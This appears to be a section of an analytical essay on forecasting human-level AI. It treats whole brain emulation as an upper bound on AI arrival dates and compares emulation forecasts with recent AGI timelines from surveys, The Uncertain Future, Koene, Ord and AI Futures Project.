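The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* uses "neuromorphic AI" in an unusual sense, to mean a software model of the human brain that is detailed enough to duplicate general intelligence, but whose programmers need not fully understand how it works. This is closer to a generic emulation than to AI that only borrows ideas from the brain. Users could assume whatever level of detail they found most plausible.

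According to *A5 Math*, one of the tool's mathematical notes, the chance that somebody has copied the brain by year t is the product of three numbers:

P(copy by t) = P(AI is possible in principle) × P(enough hardware by t) × P(enough neuroscience by t)

As in Sandberg's later model, the hardware is ready when the best-funded project can afford the computing power a brain needs. Users gave lognormal distributions for the budget and the computing power required, meaning that the logarithm of each followed a bell curve. Suppose a user guessed that a brain needs 10¹⁸ operations per second, give or take two orders of magnitude, and that the budget would be $10⁹, give or take one. The hardware would then be ready when a dollar bought 10⁹ operations per second, give or take √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2, orders of magnitude. Users also chose a year for the end of Moore's law, after which computing power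 per dollar gradually levelled off.

Users directly chose a distribution of dates for the other route, AI that does not copy the brain. *A6 Math* combines the probabilities of the two routes with the same formula as before, adding them and subtracting the probability that both succeed.

For example, a user might give an 80% chance that AI is possible, a 90% chance of enough hardware by 2050, and a 40% chance of enough neuroscience by then. The chance of a copied brain by 2050 is then about 29%. If the other route has a 30% chance of succeeding by the same date, the chance of AI by either route is about 50%. Someone sure the other route would fail would still get about 29%.

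The multiplication assumes that these uncertainties are independent, and the designers admitted that they are not. If a coarse model of the brain is good enough, both the hardware and the neuroscience will be ready early, and if every molecule matters, both will be late. Suppose these cases are equally likely, and that both requirements are met by 2050 in the first case and neither in the second. Each requirement then has a 50% chance of being met by 2050, and so does the pair, but the tool would multiply the two chances and get 25%. The same assumption makes the total too high when the tool combines the two routes, if both routes depend on the general pace of technology.

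More strangely, the user's answer about whether AI is possible in principle affects only the tool's estimate for copying the brain. A user who answered 0% would get no chance of a copied brain but would keep whatever chance they had entered for the other route.

The designers expected AI built without brain emulation to start from a theory of intelligence. Deep learning did not start from one, so users who estimated when such a theory would appear were probably forecasting the wrong event.

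### How seriously researchers took emulation

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of people which research approaches might contribute most to machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Respondents could choose several approaches from a list. Overall, 29% chose whole brain emulation, compared with 48% for cognitive science and 40% for artificial neural networks. Among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% chose emulation, while none of the respondents from the 100 most-cited authors in AI did.

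Only 29 of those 100 authors replied. If 10% of the 100 favoured emulation, a random 29 would include no supporters about 5% of the time, so support was probably low but not necessarily zero. The conference participants were unusually favourable to emulation, and seem to have supplied roughly two thirds of the votes for it. They had met in Oxford at events that Müller and Bostrom's institute hosted, four years after it published the emulation roadmap.

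The result is evidence about which route people expected to matter, but only weak evidence about the bound. Someone could be certain that emulation would work by 2070 and still not choose it, because they expected another method to succeed first. The list may also have confused people, since about 18% chose the option that no method would ever contribute, but only 4% said the chance of such machines would never reach 50%. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

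Emulation plays an even smaller part in Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review of AI timelines for Open Philanthropy. He did not consider when emulation might arrive. It appears only through a hardware estimate by AI Impacts, which used figures from an emulation workshop to suggest that AI might compete with a person earning $100 an hour sometime between 2027 and 2055. These dates are for affordable computing and don't account for scanning or neuroscience. Muehlhauser put very little weight on any forecast of this kind, partly because estimates of the brain's computation differ so much.

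Muehlhauser discussed forecasting by particular routes only as a way to judge how early AI could arrive. In this approach, a forecaster lists what current systems lack, such as long-term memory or planning, and guesses how soon anyone could supply it. The emulation argument is instead used to estimate how late AI could arrive if one particular route works. Muehlhauser's own 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years, or roughly 2026 to 2136, and contains nearly every published emulation date.

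One of his definitions suits the bounding argument well. He suggested counting a machine as human-level if it could learn 95% of occupations and cost no more than 10,000 times as much as a person. For a worker who costs $50,000 a year, the limit would be $500 million a year. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that an emulation would need 20,000 chips, which would cost around $350 million a year at $2 per chip per hour. An emulation could therefore meet the cost limit, though it would also need a very good robot body for the manual jobs.

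### Answering people who think AI is impossible

The bound is most useful against people who claim, without giving a reason, that human-level AI is impossible or centuries away. They must either reject a premise of Chalmers's emulation argument or explain why copying a brain will take so long. If they object that computers can only follow rules, they also have to say which part of the brain does something that rules cannot describe.

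A poll at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, which Müller and Bostrom published, suggests that many sceptics had not thought about this. Of 123 people, 50 said machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. But only 15 of the 110 people who answered another question said we would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. If those 110 were among the 123, at least 22 people thought that we would know enough to simulate human thought but that machines would never simulate all of human intelligence.

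These views can both be true, since perhaps nobody will use the knowledge, or perhaps "every aspect" of intelligence includes something beyond thought. But a sceptic who offers either explanation has given a reason that other people can examine. The Uncertain Future had a similar effect, because it made users estimate the probability that AI is possible before they gave any dates.

The argument is less persuasive to someone who thinks AI is centuries away, because they can accept every premise and still expect the neuroscience to take 300 years. To change their mind, a forecaster needs evidence about scanning and learning rules, and that evidence is much weaker than the evidence that brains obey physical laws. By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous conjectures, which was more direct evidence against most sceptics' views than a hypothetical brain emulation.

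### A hedge in case machine learning stalls

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AGI would probably arrive within about a decade or else take much longer. He expected effective compute, the measure Cotra used, to grow by about ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s, compared with only 1 to 1.5 per decade from Moore's law at its best. But much of this growth can happen only once. Companies can raise their spending on a model from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, but after that their budgets can grow only about as fast as the economy. Switching to chips designed specially for AI also gives a one-time gain.

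Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, thought that people had paid too little attention to the possibility that scaling will not produce AGI. If a computing cluster costing between $100 billion and $1 trillion does not produce it, employing human researchers would probably be cheaper than continuing to build bigger clusters. Progress would then depend on new ideas, some of which might have to come from the brain. Since people will know within a few years whether scaling has worked, he recommended starting work on emulation now as a hedge.

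The effect on a timeline is easy to calculate. Suppose there is a 70% chance that machine learning produces AGI by 2035, and that if it doesn't, emulation still has the 30% chance of arriving by 2064 from the earlier example. The chance of AGI by 2064 is then:

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.79

Emulation adds nine percentage points, nearly all of them after 2040. This estimate assumes that a stall in machine learning would not affect emulation research. After a stall, investors might move their money to brain research, or they might lose interest in anything connected with AI.

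Koene's argument supports brain research in general better than it supports emulation in particular. He hoped that emulation research would show how different parts of the brain combine their algorithms, which studying one region at a time would miss. He also wanted models of real circuits, built from detailed scans, so that researchers could follow a single thought from beginning to end and test what causes what. But developers could use those algorithms in neuromorphic AI without finishing the emulation. Koene also founded an organisation that promotes emulation, so he could be expected to favour it.

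His advice is about what to work on and is not a reason to assign a higher probability to late AGI. The Uncertain Future makes this distinction in its answer to a question about hedging. People should give a more important scenario more weight in their decisions without changing the probability they assign to it.

Two and a half years later, scaling had not obviously stalled, so the scenario Koene wanted to insure against looked less likely, though still possible. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people should plan for a wide range of dates, and listed founding a research field among the projects that help only if there is enough time. Brain emulation seems a good candidate because the field is so small, though Ord did not propose it.

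### If governments halt AI development

Emulation could also matter if governments banned work on more advanced AI for long enough. Suppose direct AI would otherwise arrive at date D, but a ban blocks it until date M. Leaving other routes aside, AGI then arrives at:

T = min(E, max(D, M))

If D is soon, emulation comes first only if it arrives before the ban ends. In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. On the earlier assumptions, emulation has about a 1% chance of arriving by then. A ban that lasted until 2064 would give emulation a 30% chance of coming first, and one that lasted until 2080 would give it a 45% chance.

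A ban on AI might also cover emulation. A treaty that limited large data centres could make it illegal to run even one emulated person, and a treaty that restricted capable AI tools would slow the proofreading of brain scans. For emulation to determine when human-level AI arrives, governments would have to block other AI development for decades while still allowing emulation.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that funding emulation now is valuable mainly if a global moratorium on AI lasts long enough for emulation to mature, and if emulations then substantially reduce the risk from AI. The essay describes both conditions as unlikely. Schons began working on emulation mainly to limit the dangers of AI, but has become less certain that it can help because AI is developing so fast.

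### Why recent forecasts ignore emulation

Around 2014, forecasts for brain emulation were fairly close to ordinary AI forecasts. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2040, while the median among the most-cited authors was 2050. Bostrom's book placed the technologies for emulation "very roughly" at mid-century, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. Sandberg's median for emulation was 2064. AI forecasts have since become much earlier, while emulation forecasts have barely changed.

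Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They rely mostly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. This is heavy reliance on one rough estimate, as METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

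Ord's forecast in *Broad Timelines* is much more cautious, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. The table compares these forecasts with the emulation dates from Schons and Sandberg.

| What arrives | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Transformative AI | 10% by 2029, 50% by 2038, 90% by about 2126 |
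| Human emulation, on optimistic assumptions | Late 2040s |
| Human emulation, if it ever arrives | 25% by 2053, 50% by 2064, 75% by 2080 |

Even if the forecast by Lifland and colleagues is twenty years too early, AI would still arrive well over a decade before Sandberg's median date for emulation. Ord's forecast also satisfies the bound easily, because it reaches 50% in 2038, when emulation is very unlikely to have arrived.

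Emulation could still make a difference at the late end of Ord's forecast. He leaves a 10% chance that transformative AI takes more than a century. If he was considering only other routes, an independent 60% chance of cheap emulation by then would cut this to 4%. The true effect is probably smaller, because a world without transformative AI in 2126 may well have had a catastrophe or a ban on the technology, and either could also stop emulation.

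Current timeline models generally leave emulation out, and none of the methods described here has a separate term for it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews the main ways of forecasting AGI, including expert opinion, company revenue, benchmark trends and the brain's computing power. The brain appears only as a guide to how much computation AI might need, as in Cotra's biological anchors. The group thinks such comparisons have a surprisingly good record but that benchmarks now provide better evidence. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers as ways to set the model's requirements. The November update extrapolates several measures of how far AI has automated or accelerated AI research.

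Leaving out brain emulation is reasonable for a model whose central dates fall in the next ten years, but harder to justify for the late tail of its forecast. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that the full automation of coding would come after 2085, and emulation would have a good chance of arriving by then.

Forecasters can also still use the bound to challenge some survey results. AI Futures Project reports that AI academics in 2023 gave a median date for AGI of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. If Sandberg's dates are right and emulation has a 60% chance of ever succeeding, the probability of AGI should pass 50% around 2090. Somebody who accepts those figures should think 2116 is too late, as long as emulations are cheap enough to do the work the definition requires.

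### Mistaking the bound for an estimate

AGI could arrive by routes other than emulation, so it is a mistake to treat the date of emulation as the expected date of AGI. Even a slow second route makes a large difference. Suppose direct AI had the same distribution of dates as emulation in Sandberg's model, the two were independent, and both were sure to succeed eventually. The chance that at least one had arrived would reach 50% when each had a 29% chance of having arrived. That happens in about 2055, nine years before the median for either route alone.

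Users of The Uncertain Future could make this mistake by stopping at the first graph, which covered only copying the brain. Publishing a single year makes the mistake more likely because, as Ord points out, most people take a named year as the date from which they can complain that the prediction has failed. An upper bound is especially easy to misread this way, since a forecaster who gives one expects the event to happen earlier.

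### Mistaking slow neuroscience for slow AI

Other people reason that AI must be a long way off because scientists barely understand a worm's brain. Questions at the 2006 Dartmouth conference encouraged this reasoning by asking when we would understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought. Half of those who answered one of these questions chose either "within the next 100 years or more" or "never". These answers may turn out to be right about neuroscience, but they would be bad forecasts of AI because developers did not wait for that understanding.

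In the formula T = min(E, N, D), slow neuroscience makes E later and may make N later, but D need not change. If emulation's chance of arriving by 2064 fell from 30% to 10%, the bound would weaken, but someone who gave direct AI a 90% chance by then would lower their total probability of AI by that date only from 93% to 91%. Slow progress is also weak evidence that emulation is hard, because so few people work on it.

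Koene thinks machine learning could stall and the missing ideas might have to come from the brain. If that happened, neuroscience would be better evidence about when AI will arrive. A forecaster who expects this should say what machine learning cannot do without those ideas. Otherwise, the poor state of worm models shows only that brain emulation is not imminent.
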